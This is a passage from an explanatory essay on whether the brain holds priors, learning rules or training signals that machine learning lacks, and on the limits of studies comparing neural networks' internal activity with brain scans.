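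A machine does not need a child's brain to learn about objects from a child's view, as Aw and colleagues showed by training a network on children's video. But no machine has yet learned language, objects and action together from one childhood's worth of experience. This is the best reason to think that the brain still has something engineers lack, whether a better prior, learning rule or set of training signals.

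### Borrowing only the training signals

Marblestone argues in Asterisk that machine learning has largely mastered architectures and learning rules, but not training signals. Most language models first learn to predict the next word. Developers then train them further with people's ratings and rewards for answers a computer can check. He says the brain's inborn training signals are far more varied and specific.

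Recent progress gives him some support. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Models are weak at this second kind of work, such as designing a useful experiment. The architecture and the learning rule are the same in both cases, so the difference may well come from the reward signal. But the rewards that made models good at mathematics came from proof checkers and test suites, and engineers didn't need neuroscience to think of them.

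Attempts to imitate childhood have done less well. The most popular idea in the first BabyLM competition was to order the text from simple to complex, roughly as a child's experience is ordered, and it mostly failed. The next year, no entry that combined pictures with text beat the organisers' baselines. Marblestone could reply that a fixed order poorly imitates a brain that chooses what to attend to. A fairer test would train two copies of one network on the same video from a child's camera and give only the second an inborn signal, such as the simple hand detector described earlier. If the second copy needed much less video to learn what people were doing, that would directly support his argument.

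His premise about learning rules is also open to dispute. O'Reilly would agree with most of it, since he thinks the cortex approximates backpropagation. But he also thinks higher and lower areas excite each other until they settle on one consistent interpretation, a process he describes as a search within each moment of perception. A standard transformer passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. If settling matters for learning from little data, better signals alone would not close the gap. Hawkins rejects the premise entirely because he thinks the brain's reference frames are what machines lack.

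Byrnes agrees that signals matter but expects them to need a different learner. He thinks the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented. His test is whether an AI could start a company and, over several years, build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. That task is far longer than a 27-hour horizon, but if METR's trend continued for three years, the horizon would grow about a thousandfold, to some 27,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work. Extrapolating that far is risky, for the reasons Naam gives, and running a company also depends on judgment and on learning from events, where the models are weakest.

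### Do trained networks resemble the brain?

Researchers have also compared the internal activity of trained networks with brain activity. In a typical experiment, people read sentences in a scanner, and a language model processes the same sentences. The researchers fit a linear formula that predicts the activity at each point in the brain from the model's internal numbers, then test it on sentences they had set aside.

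Because scans are noisy, researchers divide a model's score by a ceiling, the best score any model could be expected to reach given the noise. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models. The best, a version of GPT-2, reached nearly 100% of the ceiling on one set of scans and much less on others. If the ceiling is a correlation of 0.3, a model that reaches 100% of it accounts for only 9% of the variation in the raw signal.

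The scores are also easy to inflate. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the scans that Schrimpf's group had used. Scans taken close together in time resemble each other, so a random split can put nearly identical scans in both the training and test sets. With random splits, a feature that recorded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 did. With a careful split, sentence length and word position explained everything an untrained network could predict. Trained networks still did better than these simple features, though by less than the headline scores suggest.

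Even a high score that survives such checks would measure the result of learning, and different processes can reach the same result. In a 2024 paper, Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 vision networks with brain scans of people looking at pictures. Networks with different architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, predicted the visual cortex about equally well. When two architectures fit equally well, we can't use the fit to tell which one the brain resembles. All the networks had learned about the same visual world, where objects resemble one another in the same ways for any learner.

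Comparing how animals and networks learn would be more informative. Researchers could record the same neurons every day while an animal learns to sort new pictures, and train networks on the same pictures in the same order. Backpropagation and a Hebbian rule might end with similar representations, but they should differ in which layers change first and in which mistakes the networks make during training.

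### Two inferences to keep apart

The transformer learned text, images, sound and movement with one design and one learning rule. This shows that a general learner is possible, but not that the brain is one. The transformer's success doesn't change what biologists have found in mice that dig their species' kind of burrow, ferrets that see with their auditory cortex, and synapses that strengthen when activity rises.

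The success of one design does not rule out others. Some sorting methods compare neighbouring items in a list and swap them, while others split the list in two, sort each half and merge the halves. They give the same answer but need different amounts of time and memory. The brain and the transformer may differ in the same way, with the brain using less data and the transformer able to process a library's worth of text in a few weeks.

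A transformer's failures also don't show that machines need the brain's architecture. When a transformer forgets or miscounts the mugs, the cause may be its design, but it may also be the data, the training signal or a detail of the optimiser, as Han and colleagues found. The brain is proof that a physical system can keep learning for decades from little experience. To show that machines need the brain's way of doing so, researchers would have to add one feature of the brain to a system that lacked the ability, find that the ability appeared, and then fail to produce it by other means.
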